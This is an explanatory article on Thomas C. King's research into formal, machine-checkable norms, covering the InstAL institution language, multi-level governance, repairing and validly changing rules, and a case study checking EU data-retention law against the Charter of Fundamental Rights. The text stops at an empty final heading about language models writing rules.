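# Thomas C. King's research on machine-checkable norms and the governance of autonomous agents

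## How a computer can check behaviour against rules

Thomas C. King is a computer scientist who has worked on writing laws, contracts and similar rules in a form that a computer can apply. The fullest account of the method is *Governing Governance* (2016), the doctoral thesis he defended at Delft University of Technology on 27 October that year. The month before, he had started at Lancaster University as a postdoctoral researcher on commitments between software agents. *Dr Thomas King*, Lancaster's page for him as a former member of staff, lists two papers from 2017. By February 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab, according to *Dr. Thomas King wins the 2018 Simon Award* (2018), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of a prize for research in computing and philosophy. There he turned to the ethics of AI and to AI-crime, meaning crime in which AI plays an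 essential part. He has since moved to software engineering. *Thomas King*, an undated staff page from TransitionZero, gives his post as senior software engineer and describes backend work, not research on norms.

His doctoral research is in the field of normative multi-agent systems. In this field, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings with some independence, whether a person, a company or a program, and a multi-agent system is a group of agents in a common environment. Such a group is difficult to steer when nobody controls all of its members. One response is to give it an institution, which is a formal set of rules that defines what events mean and what agents must or must not do. Legislation and a contract between two firms are both institutions in this sense.

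### Why the rules must be breakable

A programmer who writes every agent in a system can build the right behaviour into each one. This is not possible in an open system, where different programmers write the agents and nobody knows in advance which ones will join. SHINE, the Delft project that funded King's doctorate, faced this problem. It aimed to collect environmental data, such as rainfall and pollution levels, from sensors that other people already owned, including the ones in their phones. An agent on somebody's phone has an obvious reason to switch the sensor off, which is to save the battery.

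There are two broad ways to make agents follow rules. Regimentation makes it impossible to break a rule, for example by using a barrier to keep anyone without a ticket off the station platform. Enforcement leaves the violation possible but attaches a consequence. A passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and a guard may throw anyone who refuses to pay off the train. King gives two reasons for preferring enforcement. Regimentation requires control over the agents or their environment, which a designer often lacks. It also prevents agents from breaking a rule when some situations justify it, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit in an emergency.

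Enforcing a rule requires detecting when someone breaks it. A fine for travelling without a ticket is useless if nobody can tell who had one, and the facts in legal cases are rarely that simple. Before a court or a program can determine that a company broke a data protection rule, it has to establish whether the company's actions counted as "processing personal data".

### Rules that create facts

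For this step King relies on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two kinds of rule. Some rules, such as "drive on the right", regulate an activity that could exist without them. Others, such as the rules of chess, make the activity possible. Without them people could still move pieces around a board, but nobody could castle or give checkmate.

Searle called rules like those of chess constitutive and gave them the standard form "A counts as B in context C". A counts-as rule gives an event or fact a social or legal meaning. For example, a piece of paper with certain markings counts as money in the European Union. The rules also form chains. Storing communications metadata, such as the time and place of a phone call, counts as storing personal data, which in turn counts as non-consensual data processing in the context where the person has not consented.

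Counts-as rules create the categories they describe, although they are easy to confuse with ordinary statements of cause and effect. If only metadata and the content of messages count as personal data, then a record that is neither is not personal data. A computer can therefore treat an institutional fact as false whenever no rule produces it. The same inference fails for cause and effect, since rain makes the grass wet but the grass may also be wet without rain if a sprinkler has been on.

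Norms are the regulative rules, which impose an obligation or a prohibition in stated circumstances. One way to write a norm is as a verdict, such as "storing metadata counts as compliance". King instead writes norms that add an explicit obligation or prohibition to the current facts, where a program can look it up. This also makes it simpler to write norms about other norms, which he calls higher-order norms.

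### An institution as InstAL models it

King built his formal language on InstAL, the Institution Action Language, which Cliffe, De Vos and Padget had developed earlier. Marina De Vos and Julian Padget, of the University of Bath, became his co-authors. The version described here comes from King, De Vos and colleagues (2017), *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking*.

An institution in this language deals with events, which happen at a moment, such as "Ada consents", and fluents, which are statements whose truth can change over time, such as "Ada has consented". Observable events are things somebody does in the world outside the institution, and institutional events are what those actions count as under the rules. A state is the set of fluents that are true at one point, and a trace is a sequence of observable events, real or hypothetical, that the program checks for compliance.

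Some fluents record powers. Anyone at an auction can raise a hand, but it counts as a bid only if that person is a registered bidder. InstAL represents this power with a fluent pow(e), and a counts-as rule produces the institutional event e only while pow(e) holds. If an agent without the power raises a hand, the gesture has no effect in the institution, but it doesn't break a rule either.

King and colleagues define an institution as a tuple ⟨E, F, C, G, D, Δ⟩. E and F are its events and fluents, and Δ is the set of fluents that hold at the start. C contains the rules that start and end fluents. G contains the counts-as rules for events, and maps an event and a context to further institutional events. A context is a list of fluents that must hold and fluents that must not. D, which original InstAL lacks, derives fluents from other fluents, and King needs it mainly to read concrete norms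 as more abstract ones.

With these parts, the institution moves from one state to the next in a fixed way. When an observable event occurs, the rules in G add every institutional event that it counts as, then whatever those events count as, until there is nothing new to add. The program compares these events with the obligations and prohibitions in the current state and adds an event for each one that an agent has met or broken. Finally, the rules in C start some fluents and end others. A fluent that these rules control carries over unless a rule ends it, so nobody has to restate Ada's consent at each step.

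### When an agent meets or breaks a norm

Every obligation and prohibition has an aim and a deadline, written obl(aim, deadline) and pro(aim, deadline). The aim and the deadline can each be an event, a fluent or another norm.

An obligation requires the aim to occur no later than the deadline. The aim discharges the obligation, meaning that the agent has fulfilled it. If the deadline comes first, the obligation is violated. A prohibition forbids the aim before the deadline. The deadline discharges the prohibition, but if the aim comes first, the prohibition is violated. If the aim and the deadline occur in the same step, both kinds of norm are discharged.

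By these two definitions, obl(a, d) is discharged and violated under exactly the same conditions as pro(d, a). The language also has two special events, *now*, which occurs at every step, and *never*, which does not occur. A permanent ban on unfair processing of Ada's data is written pro(unfairDataProcessing(ada), never). An obligation with the deadline *now* requires the aim to be achieved immediately. By the same definitions, a prohibition with the deadline *now* has no effect, because *now* discharges it before anyone can break it.

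An example that King and colleagues take from British law shows the definitions at work. The UK's Data Retention Regulations of 2009 required communications providers to store metadata. In the authors' formal version, a provider that receives a request from a law enforcement official must hand over the data within one month. With an official called Charles, a user called Ada and a provider called isp, the duty is:

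obl(provideData(isp, charles, ada), time(m1))

The term time(m1) stands for the month running out. In the check, this is an event like any other, and only its place in the trace matters. A small institution for this duty can start with three fluents: Charles is a law enforcement official, requests have power, and hand-overs have power. It then needs four rules.

1. Charles's message to the provider counts as a request for Ada's data.
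2. The provider's sending of the file counts as providing the data.
3. A request starts the obligation, in the context that Charles is a law enforcement official.
4. Discharge or violation of the obligation ends it.

| Trace | Step | Observable event | Result in the institution | Duty in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | Charles's message | Request | Yes |
| Compliant | 2 | Provider sends file | Data provided, duty discharged | No |
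| Compliant | 3 | Month runs out | Nothing | No |
| Non-compliant | 1 | Charles's message | Request | Yes |
| Non-compliant | 2 | Month runs out | Duty violated | No |
| Non-compliant | 3 | Provider sends file | Data provided | No |

In the second trace, the late file does not undo the violation because the obligation has already ended. A designer who wants a penalty can add a rule under which the violation creates a new obligation to punish the provider within six months.

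The result depends on the fourth rule. Each check uses only the current state and the events of the current step, so if the obligation stayed in force after the provider had met it, the end of the month would produce a violation in the compliant trace as well.

In a third trace, the provider sends the file before Charles asks for it, and the month after his request passes without another file being sent. The program reports a violation even though Charles already has the data, because the aim is the event of providing data and no such event followed the request. If the aim were a fluent, such as "Charles has Ada's data", the same trace would be compliant. The legislator might have meant either, so the person who formalises the rules has to choose.

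The example also shows how King changed InstAL, which forbids whatever is not permitted, so that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. If the provider sends Charles the file and nobody ever asks for it, there is no violation, because no rule in the miniature institution prohibits sending it. In InstAL, the same act would be a violation unless a rule permitted it. King and colleagues made the switch because the European and British laws in their case study are permissive in this way, and their formal rules could then stay close to the legal text. If an encoder forgets a permission in InstAL, the result is a false alarm, which somebody will probably notice, but when a prohibition is missing in King's version, violations of it go unreported.

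### From one trace to every trace

Working through a real statute this way by hand would be tedious, so King and colleagues translate the institution into a program for an answer-set solver. The translation is sound and complete, meaning the program produces the same results as the mathematical definitions.

Answer-set programming is a form of logic programming in which the programmer writes rules of the form "this is so if these things are so and those are not", and a solver finds every set of facts that obeys them. Each fact in a set must also have a justification that traces back through the rules, so the solver cannot simply assume it. This suits counts-as rules well, since an institutional fact exists only if a rule produces it. In such a program, a violation is defined roughly as "an obligation is violated at this step if it is in force, its deadline occurs, and nothing shows that it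 is discharged".

When the trace is fixed, the solver has no choices to make, so a well-formed institution gives one answer set. This contains the whole history of states and events, which the user searches for violations. A badly formed institution may have no answer set. For example, a rule might count violating the hand-over duty as providing the data. The violation would then discharge the duty, but a discharged duty cannot be violated, so no consistent set of facts exists. King and colleagues treat this as a fault in the institution that its designer should repair.

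Checking one trace shows whether somebody broke the rules in a particular case, which is what a court usually needs to know. A legislator wants to test cases before the rules come into force, which is possible because King lets the events in a trace be hypothetical. An answer-set program can also generate the traces. One extra rule makes the solver pick an observable event for each step, up to a chosen length, so that each answer set is one possible history with all its consequences. Another rule can remove the histories that contain no violation, which leaves a complete list of the ways to break the norm within that length.

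The data request has three observable events, which makes 27 possible traces of three steps. If each event happens once, and the month can run out only after the request that starts it, three traces are left. Two of them contain a violation, one because the file is late and the other because it comes before the request. A designer who tested only the obvious cases could easily miss the second.

A search limited to two steps would have missed this violation, because the duty is still open after file and then request, and the violation appears only at the third step. Longer searches also quickly require much more computation, as three events over ten steps allow 59,049 traces. A solver can discard many of these without examining each one, but a search that finds no violation still rules them out only for traces up to the chosen length.

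## Rules that govern other rules

A program can list every way to break a contract without checking whether the contract's terms are good. Whoever writes an institution is autonomous too, and may include obligations that harm the agents under it or conflict with a wider policy. King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, treat this as another case of the problem of governing autonomous agents. If an institution can guide agents whom nobody controls, another institution can guide the people who write institutions.

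Political scientists call this arrangement, in which higher-level institutions govern those below them, multi-level governance. An EU directive, for example, tells member states what their national laws must achieve. In his thesis, King cites Eichener's study of European workplace safety rules. Because the same directive bound every country, none could relax its standards to undercut the others on labour costs. The principle of subsidiarity limits such control by leaving to local institutions whatever they can do themselves.

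SHINE, the project that funded the thesis, had a practical use for this arrangement. Organisations with weather radars might want to sell their data, while phone owners might prefer to share theirs in a common pool, and a single set of rules would suit neither group. King proposes a minimal upper institution that requires useful data and penalties for false data but lets each network choose its own incentives.

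### How the tiers work

In the 2015 framework, tier 1 imposes norms on agents, and each higher tier imposes norms on the norms of the tier below. Norms in tier 2 and above are therefore higher-order norms, meaning that their aim or deadline is another norm. For example, pro(obl(a, d), e) forbids the lower institution from having the obligation obl(a, d) in force before e.

To make this check possible, the program passes the obligations and prohibitions in force in tier 1 up to tier 2, along with any events in which an agent meets or breaks one. Tier 2 can then test those norms against its own, just as tier 1 tests the behaviour of agents. However, tier 2 can start and end only its own norms, so it cannot delete a norm in tier 1.

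A rule that violates a higher-order norm remains in force. If tier 2 prohibits a duty and tier 1 imposes it anyway, the duty still binds the agent, and the program reports that tier 1 has broken a rule. Tier 1's designer can then remove the offending norm, replace it with a permitted one that serves the same goal, or keep it because its benefits outweigh the drawbacks of non-compliance. In *Governing Government*, a two-page summary of his doctoral project, King (2015) argues that forcing the designer to comply is impossible because the designer is autonomous, and that it would violate subsidiarity anyway.

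A rule that designers can break needs enforcement. The philosopher von Wright (1983), in *Norms of higher order*, described higher-order norms as a way for a higher authority to transmit its will through a lower one to the people at the bottom. King concludes that this requires enforcement in two places. Suppose a policy requires every contract to include a duty to pay for photographs. The policy is useless if contracts can omit the duty without penalty, or if they include it but nobody enforces payment. The 2015 framework detects violations between tiers but does not model the punishment for them.

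### A contract that breaks a policy

The paper's example is a contract for photographs of weather damage. A requester wants pictures from a wide area and offers contracts to people with phones. The contract is the tier-1 institution. The tier-2 institution is a service policy written by the provider, the person who would take the pictures. The provider rejects any contract that does not comply with the policy.

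The contract and the policy impose four norms between them. In simplified form, without the names of the two parties, they are:

| Institution | What starts the norm | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Request for a photograph in street a | obl(providePhoto(a), leave(a)) |
| Contract | Request for the provider's location in street b | obl(provideLocation(b), leave(b)) |
| Policy | Request for a photograph in street a | obl(acceptRequest(a), obl(providePhoto(a), leave(a))) |
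| Policy | Provider enters street b, which is sensitive | pro(obl(provideLocation(b), leave(b)), leave(b)) |

The contract requires the provider to supply the photograph, or reveal the location, before leaving the street. The policy requires the provider to have accepted the request before the contract imposes the duty to supply the photograph. While the provider is in a sensitive street, the policy also prohibits the contract from imposing a duty to reveal the location.

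In this version of the language, unlike the later one described above, a norm ends automatically once somebody has met or broken it, and an obligation is met only if the aim comes strictly before the deadline.

King and colleagues test the contract on a trace of three events.

1. The requester asks for a photograph in street a. This starts the contract's duty to provide one and, at the same moment, the policy's requirement that acceptance come first. The deadline for acceptance has therefore already arrived, and the program reports a violation of the policy at the next step. The provider could not have prevented this, because a single event starts both norms.
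2. The provider enters street b, which counts as leaving street a. The provider has not supplied the photograph and so violates the contract. Since street b is sensitive, the policy now prohibits a duty to reveal the location.
3. The requester asks for the provider's location. The contract makes no exception for sensitive places, so it imposes the duty, and the program reports another violation of the policy at the step after that.

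The trace thus contains two second-order violations, both by the contract, and one ordinary violation by the provider. Because these belong to different tiers, the provider's failure to send a photograph has no bearing on whether the contract was acceptable, and the contract's faults do not excuse the provider.

The example depends on the convenient assumption that a trusted third party can confirm that the provider is in a sensitive place without revealing the provider's location.

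### Repairing the contract

Rejecting the contract would protect the provider, but the requester would get no photographs. King and colleagues therefore use the violations to find repairs. Their method is inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples and some background knowledge. Here the two second-order violations are examples of what must not happen, and the program looks for the smallest changes to the contract that prevent them. The paper shows two of its suggestions:

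- The duty to provide a photograph starts when the provider accepts the request, not when the requester makes it.
- The duty to reveal the location starts only if the location is not sensitive.

With both changes, the same three events produce no violations. The request for a photograph creates no duty because the provider has not accepted it, so the provider is free to leave street a. The request for the location has no effect in street b. The search guarantees a repair only for the trace it was given, so the designer has to check the new contract against other traces.

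The 2015 method measures the size of a change by counting changes to the text of the rules. King, Li and colleagues (2016) returned to the problem in *Revising institutions governed by institutions for compliant regulations*. The thesis chapter that grew out of that paper measures a change by its effect on what the rules produce, counting the facts that differ between the old and new institutions over the whole trace.

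In one of the chapter's examples, a network that collects sound recordings forbids its users to turn off their microphones, and a government's institution prohibits that ban in private places. Removing the ban altogether would be a simple solution, but users could then turn off their microphones everywhere. The program instead suggests two new rules, one that lifts the ban when a user enters a private place and one that restores it when the user leaves. This changes the text more than removing the ban would, but the network keeps most of its recordings.

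This is a better measure of what the designer wanted, though still crude, since it gives every changed fact the same weight. The search also takes so much computation that King had to resolve the cases of non-compliance one at a time and then test the repairs together. The program searches only some of the possible revisions, so it may miss a smaller repair.

### Violating a rule or cancelling it

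Other researchers had already formalised hierarchies of rules, but with different effects. In a 2003 paper by Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre, a permission from a higher authority overrides a contrary obligation from a lower one. In the photograph contract, a higher permission to keep a sensitive location secret would override the duty to reveal it, so the provider could stay silent without breaking any rule.

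In King's framework, the provider who stays silent breaks the contract, even though the contract should never have imposed the duty. This is harmless if the rules are checked before anybody signs, but it is a serious drawback once they are in force, because the agent remains bound by a bad rule until somebody changes it. Overriding the lower rule protects the agent at once, but prevents that rule's designer from choosing another way to comply. Which approach is better depends on whether the higher authority has the power to cancel the lower rule or can only demand that somebody else change it.

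Also in 2003, Fabiola López y López and Michael Luck described legislative norms, which determine who may create or abolish rules. Their norms govern changing a rule, while King's govern the obligations and prohibitions the rule produces. A contract with an objectionable clause therefore passes King's check on any trace in which nothing triggers the clause. King and colleagues point out that their check can still help judge a proposed change by showing whether the new rule would lead to a violation in some circumstances.

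They also acknowledge that this does not quite match how directives work. A country breaches an EU directive when its legislation as a whole fails to comply, not when somebody triggers one of its rules. The check also works only if the tiers share a vocabulary. It detects the duty to reveal the location because both institutions use the term provideLocation. If the contract required GPS coordinates, the check would miss it.

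### When a change of rules is valid

A repaired contract or law also has to come into force. A legal system has rules about who can change its rules and how, so writing a new sentence into the statute book is not enough to change the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called these secondary rules. In *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016), King, Dignum and Jonker write them as counts-as rules of the form "A counts as modifying a rule in context C". In one of their examples, a government has two members, Ada and Bertrand, whose joint vote counts as changing a rule as long as neither is a criminal.

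Each rule in this framework has an identifier and has effects only while active. The event mod(act, id, t) activates the rule called id from time t, and mod(deact, id, t) deactivates it. Because t can be in the past, the framework must also track different versions of history. A successful change moves the institution to a new version, which starts from the same initial state and runs through the same observable events under the new rules. The old version remains available for comparison.

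The comparison matters when the validity of a change depends on what the change would do. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, forbids retroactive criminalisation. King and colleagues apply this to a change in British tax law by adding the following condition to the rules for changing rules:

PaS(P → (PrV(¬oblt) → ¬oblt))

Here oblt means that a person must pay tax. PrV refers to the same moment in the previous version, P is true of moments before the new version replaced the previous one, and PaS means "in all past states". In words, the new version must not create a past duty to pay tax that did not exist in the previous version.

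In this case, the original rule taxes a UK resident who belongs to a business partnership based in Jersey. After a court challenge, the government retroactively limits the tax to partnerships in the UK, which removes the resident's duty to pay for the first year. A third rule extends the tax to foreign partnerships again, but applies to the past only where the duty already existed, so the resident must pay from the second year on. The government then tries to deactivate the third rule and restore the original one from the beginning.

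Without the human rights condition, both changes succeed and the resident owes tax for the first year after all. With the condition, the third rule still disappears, since removing a tax duty criminalises nobody. But the original rule does not return, because it would create a duty in the first year that the previous version did not contain, so the government is left with no tax rule.

This result is strange for a government that wanted to replace one tax rule with another. It arises because the framework evaluates the two changes separately, whereas a real parliament would probably intend them as a package. The example also stretches the Convention's ban, which concerns criminal offences, since owing tax is not in itself a crime. But it clearly shows how a rule change can fail because of its hypothetical effects.

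### Changes that undo themselves

Such conditions make validity circular, because whether a change takes effect depends on a history that exists only if it does. A consistent answer usually exists, but a retroactive change to the rules for changing rules can produce a paradox.

In one case, a rule gives a parliament the power to deactivate rules, including retroactively. The parliament votes to deactivate that rule from a time before the vote. If the vote succeeds, the parliament lacked the power when it voted, so the vote cannot have succeeded. If the vote fails, the parliament had the power, so the vote should have succeeded.

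King and colleagues resolve this by making rule changes optional wherever they could cause such a contradiction. They construct a history, use its rule changes to construct another, and continue until a history reproduces itself. Several histories may do this, including some in which valid-looking changes fail to happen. The definition therefore selects those with as many successful rule changes as possible, giving priority to the earliest point where the histories differ. In the parliament's case, no consistent history contains the deactivation, so the vote takes place but the rule stays active.

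The paper gives a proof sketch that at least one acceptable history always exists, whereas in the compliance checker a rule that undermines itself can leave the solver without an answer. A paradoxical vote therefore fails without making the whole legal system inconsistent. A parliament could still give up its power from tomorrow, because the rule would be active at the time of the vote.

Retroactive changes can also undo other changes without paradox. In another case, a parliament introduces a duty to paint new fences white, and somebody builds a fence. A monarch retroactively repeals the duty, and the parliament then retroactively removes the monarch's power to repeal rules. The repeal fails in the new version of history, so the duty to paint the fence returns.

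The framework cannot express a rule that explicitly blocks retroactive changes, such as the US Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws. Its only way to prevent such changes is to leave out any rule that would make them possible. The paper also provides definitions but no working program, and suggests answer-set programming as a way to build one.

### How design and enactment fit together

In his thesis, King combines higher-order norms with rules about how to change rules. He describes institution designers as "loosely tied" in what they should write and "strongly tied" in how they can enact it. Designers can break a higher-order norm, so it is a soft constraint. A rule about how to change rules is a hard constraint, because trying to change the law any other way has no legal effect.

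One kind of constraint determines whether a law is valid, and the other determines whether it complies with the higher institution's rules. If a parliament follows the correct procedure but ignores a directive, it makes a valid law that does not comply, and the country may face a penalty. If it ignores the procedure, it makes no new law. A legislator can therefore check a draft against the higher institution, repair it, and then work out how to enact it. Courts and citizens can later use the same reasoning to establish which rules are in force and whether those rules comply.

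The thesis does not combine the two analyses in a single formal system. The chapter on enactment does not define when somebody violates an obligation and does not include higher-order norms, while the tiers assume that the rules stay the same throughout a trace. Anyone wanting to answer both questions about a law would have to use the two frameworks separately.

They would also have to decide which constraints are hard, which the legal text may not specify. In the tax case, the human rights condition is a hard constraint, so the restored tax never comes into force and the resident owes nothing. Elsewhere in the thesis, human rights charters are higher-level institutions that legislators can violate. If the ban on retroactive criminalisation worked that way, the restored tax would breach the Convention, but the resident would have to pay it until somebody changed the law.

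## Checking concrete rules against vague principles

The tiers described above can compare two norms only if both use the same terms, and human rights charters rarely use the terms of ordinary legislation. For example, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that personal data be processed fairly. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required member states to make phone and internet companies store their customers' metadata. A program that searches the directive's duties for "unfair data processing" finds nothing, so it reports no conflict.

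King and colleagues' 2017 framework reinterprets the concrete duty before checking it. As before, the lower institution's norms pass up to the higher one. The higher institution's counts-as rules then determine what each norm means in more abstract terms, and the program checks the abstract version. This reinterpretation is norm abstraction, and King and colleagues call the relation between the concrete and the abstract norm "deontological counts-as". Counts-as rules depend on context, so whether a duty complies with a charter can change from one day to the next.

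### From a concrete norm to an abstract one

Obligations and prohibitions need different rules. Suppose that a counts as b:

- An obligation to do a before a deadline counts as an obligation to do b before that deadline.
- A prohibition on b follows only if the institution prohibits everything that counts as b.

The difference arises because anyone who does a has also done b, but someone who avoids a may still do b in another way. For example, suppose that only storing metadata and storing message content count as storing personal data. Someone who stores no metadata may still store personal data by storing message content.

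| Concrete norms | Abstract norm that follows |
|---|---|
| Obligation to store metadata | Obligation to store personal data |
| Prohibition on storing content | None |
| Prohibitions on storing content and on storing metadata | Prohibition on storing personal data |

The result in the last row depends on institutional facts existing only when some rule produces them. If a legislator later decides that a third kind of data is personal, the two prohibitions no longer amount to a general one.

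Deadlines follow the opposite pattern because obl(a, d) is equivalent to pro(d, a), so the deadline of an obligation is the aim of a prohibition. A duty to hand over data within a month counts as a duty to hand it over before any "undue delay" if only the passing of a month counts as undue delay. If the passing of a week also counted, the abstract duty would not follow, which is correct because a company could take three weeks and meet the concrete duty but not the abstract one.

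King and colleagues discuss a philosophical objection to these inferences. Replacing one description with another can make a true statement about somebody's beliefs false. Sir Lancelot never existed, but John may believe that King Arthur killed Sir Lancelot without believing that King Arthur killed a person who never existed. Obligations may work the same way. If a legislature requires companies to store metadata but denies that metadata is personal data, it would be odd to conclude that it requires them to store personal data.

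King and his co-authors reply by assuming that whoever puts "a counts as b" into an institution, by writing the rule or interpreting the law, also means that people ought to treat a as b. King credits a correspondence with Searle for making this assumption explicit. The assumption is reasonable when one body writes both the duty and the counts-as rule. It is less obvious between levels, because the people who drafted the directive did not write the Charter. But a court that reviews a directive applies its own reading of the Charter, whether or not the drafters share it. The inference therefore explains what the directive requires in the Charter's terms, but not what its drafters intended.

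### Three levels of data retention law

The paper's case study has three institutions. The UK's Data Retention Regulations of 2009 are at the bottom, the directive they implement is above them, and the Charter is at the top. The authors run the program on a trace of 17 events.

In the first six events, Ada uses her provider's service, the provider stores her metadata, and Charles, the law enforcement official, requests her data. Ada then signs a consent form and uses the service again, and the provider stores her metadata again. The remaining events test other rules. For example, Charles twice requests the data of a man called Bertrand, and the provider has to hand it over only the second time, after Charles has opened an investigation into him.

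Some of these later events illustrate the prohibition rule. The UK rules prohibit storing voice recordings, email subjects, email bodies and text messages, and these four prohibitions together count as a prohibition on storing content. When Ada consents to the storage of her voice recordings, that prohibition ends, and so does the general one. Bertrand, who works for the data regulator, bans storage in New Zealand. This does not count as a ban on storage outside the EU, because data can still be stored in other non-EU countries, so he has to impose the wider ban separately.

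The UK rules meet each of the directive's requirements whenever it arises in the trace. The directive requires the UK to prohibit the storage of content, to impose a duty to store metadata, to ensure that companies keep the metadata for between 6 and 24 months, and to impose a duty to provide it on request without undue delay.

The paper's introduction gives the UK retention period as 13 months, while its case study prohibits deletion before 12 months and requires it before 13. *The Data Retention (EC Directive) Regulations 2009* (2009) require providers to keep data for 12 months and then destroy it, but allow them to carry out deletions at monthly intervals. Some data may therefore be kept for almost 13 months, which probably explains the case study's version. Both figures are well within the directive's limits, so the discrepancy does not change the result.

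The one-month deadline for handing over data is harder to find in the law. Under the regulations, companies must store data in a form they can transmit "without undue delay", which is the directive's own phrase. The real regulations therefore comply on this point almost by repeating the directive, while the paper's version requires the program to perform an abstraction that the legal text did not need.

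### How the directive violates the Charter

The directive does worse against the Charter. The program reports four violated prohibitions when Ada first uses the service and three when she uses it again after consenting.

| What the formal Charter prohibits | What counts as doing it | Before consent | After consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair data processing | Requiring the storage of personal data without consent | Violated | Not violated |
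| Disrespect for privacy | Requiring the storage of personal data | Violated | Violated |
| Leaving data unprotected | Requiring the storage of personal data that is not anonymised | Violated | Violated |
| Lack of independent control | Requiring data processing without a ban on storage outside the EU | Violated | Violated |

The violation concerning unfair processing takes the most steps to derive. When Ada uses the service, the directive requires the UK to impose a duty on her provider:

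obl(obl(storeData(isp, ada, metadata), now), now)

The program reinterprets this norm in the Charter's terms as follows.

1. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data. The directive therefore obliges the UK to oblige the provider to store personal data.
2. Storing personal data counts as non-consensual processing if the person has not consented. Ada has not, so the directive obliges the UK to oblige non-consensual processing.
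3. An obligation to process data non-consensually counts as unfair data processing. Since the directive obliges the UK to create such an obligation, it obliges unfair data processing.
4. An obligation to process data unfairly also counts as unfair data processing, so the fluent unfairDataProcessing(ada) becomes true.
5. The Charter contains pro(unfairDataProcessing(ada), never), and the program reports a violation.

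The fourth step is a decision about what the Charter's words cover. It does not follow from the duty alone, because a duty to do something does not mean that anybody has done it. The authors' formalisation of the Charter has no higher-order norms, so nothing in it explicitly prohibits the directive from imposing a duty. Without the fourth step, the program would find an obligation and a prohibition that contradict each other but no violation. The step lets it find that the directive violates the Charter even if the provider never stores anything.

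Once Ada has consented, the rule about non-consensual processing no longer applies. The derivation stops at a duty to store personal data, which still violates the other three prohibitions.

King and colleagues also say that the lack of independent control has disappeared by the end of the trace, because Bertrand has banned storage outside the EU. The trace does not really test this, because Ada never uses the service after the ban. The directive therefore imposes no new storage duty, and there would be no violation even without the ban.

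### What the court decided

In April 2014 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*, which matches the program's result. The court's reasoning, however, is rather different from the derivation above.

The court held that retaining this metadata is processing of personal data, which supports the first step. It also found that the directive seriously interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection. Because EU law allows proportionate limits on these rights, the court also had to consider whether the interference served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary.

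The Court of Justice accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retained data could help. The directive failed because it went too far. It covered practically the whole European population, including people with no link to any crime. It set no objective limits on the authorities' access to the data and did not require prior approval from a court or independent body. The retention period did not depend on how useful the data was, the safeguards against abuse were weak, and companies could keep the data outside the EU.

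The court's reasoning here does not rely on consent. The word appears in the judgment only in a quotation from an earlier directive on electronic privacy. The Charter's wording also counts against treating a lack of consent as unfair in itself, since it allows processing based on consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law" (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Article 8*). King and colleagues nevertheless attribute the consent rule to the court. The case study's most striking result, that Ada's signature removes one of the violations, therefore has no basis in the judgment.

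The prohibition on lacking independent control is closer to what the court held, since the court criticised the directive for not requiring storage within the EU. But the court objected to an omission in the directive itself, whereas in the paper's account a ban by a national regulator solves the problem.

Leaving out proportionality matters more than the error about consent. In the formal Charter, any duty to store personal data counts as disrespecting privacy. A law requiring companies to store named suspects' data for a month, with a judge's approval, would therefore violate the formal Charter just as the directive does, although the court left room for such narrower laws. An encoder could get closer to the judgment with rules such as "access without prior review counts as excessive interference", but the court weighed the directive's defects together and did not say which of them would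 have been enough alone.

In any case, the program could not have predicted the ruling, because the authors wrote the counts-as rules after the judgment and say that the formal Charter incorporates it. The case study shows that the framework can apply an interpretation across three levels of law and update the result as the facts change. To test prediction, somebody would have to apply the rules from one judgment, unchanged, to a different law. The UK's new data retention regulations are a candidate. They replaced the old ones on 31 July 2014, less than four months after the ruling, according to the official record, *The Data Retention (EC Directive) Regulations 2009 (revoked)* (2009).

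### What the proofs guarantee

The paper's soundness theorem guarantees that every result the program produces follows from the formal definitions, and its completeness theorem guarantees that the program produces every result that follows from them. Both theorems also cover norm abstraction.

This is useful, because mistakes in such a complex translation are easy to make and hard to see. But the theorems start from an institution that somebody has already formalised. They hold equally for a Charter with the consent rule, a Charter without it, and one that permits everything. No theorem of this kind could show that the formal rules match the law, because the law is not a mathematical object.

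Other researchers have noticed the same gap. *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems*, by Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues, quotes a 2016 paper by Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, which found that most methods of checking compliance neglect whether they represent the norms faithfully. Casanovas and colleagues propose validating models of legal governance empirically. A modest version for the data retention case would be to ask lawyers who had not seen the program's output whether each counts-as rule appears in the judgment. They would probably not have found the consent rule there.

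### What the checks cost

The data request showed how quickly the number of traces grows when the solver chooses every event. A user can limit this growth by fixing part of the trace. If there are |E| possible events and m unspecified places in the trace, the solver may have to produce |E|^m answer sets. With ten events, two unspecified places give 100 answer sets and six give a million.

Nested norms also make the program larger. Each obligation has an equivalent prohibition, so an obligation to impose an obligation can be written in four ways, and another level of nesting makes it eight. The program needs rules that connect these forms. In the authors' worst-case formula, those rules have a size of 8 for an ordinary norm, 16 for a norm about a norm and 32 for one more level, at every time step and in every institution. The size grows exponentially with the depth of nesting, but the directive's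 duties need only two levels, and few laws are likely to need many more.

Abstraction also makes the program larger, in the worst case by an amount that grows with the number of counts-as rules multiplied by the number of norms. Doubling both would make this part of the program about four times as large. For a whole legal code, abstraction could add more to the program than the nesting does. The paper gives the program's size but not its running time, so it is hard to say how large a body of law it could handle in practice.

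### Time and vocabulary

King and colleagues acknowledge two limits on what the framework can abstract, one of which concerns time. A duty to send data within a month might reasonably count as a duty to send it quickly, but the framework cannot derive this because its counts-as rules connect single events or fluents, and "sent before the month ran out" is a relation between two events. The case study avoids the problem by turning "undue delay" into an event that can serve as a deadline. King and colleagues think a general solution needs a full temporal logic, which would also have to specify when the abstract fact begins to hold. For instance, it is unclear whether somebody has acted quickly from the moment of sending or only once the month is over.

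The other limit is that the method still needs a shared vocabulary, as the 2015 framework did. Abstraction connects a specific term to a more general one, but it assumes that the specific term means the same thing at every level. In the case study, all three institutions use the word "metadata". The real directive uses "data" and the UK regulations use "communications data", with nearly identical definitions. A lawyer would see at once that the two terms are equivalent, but someone has to encode that equivalence for the program.

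### Whether language models can write the rules

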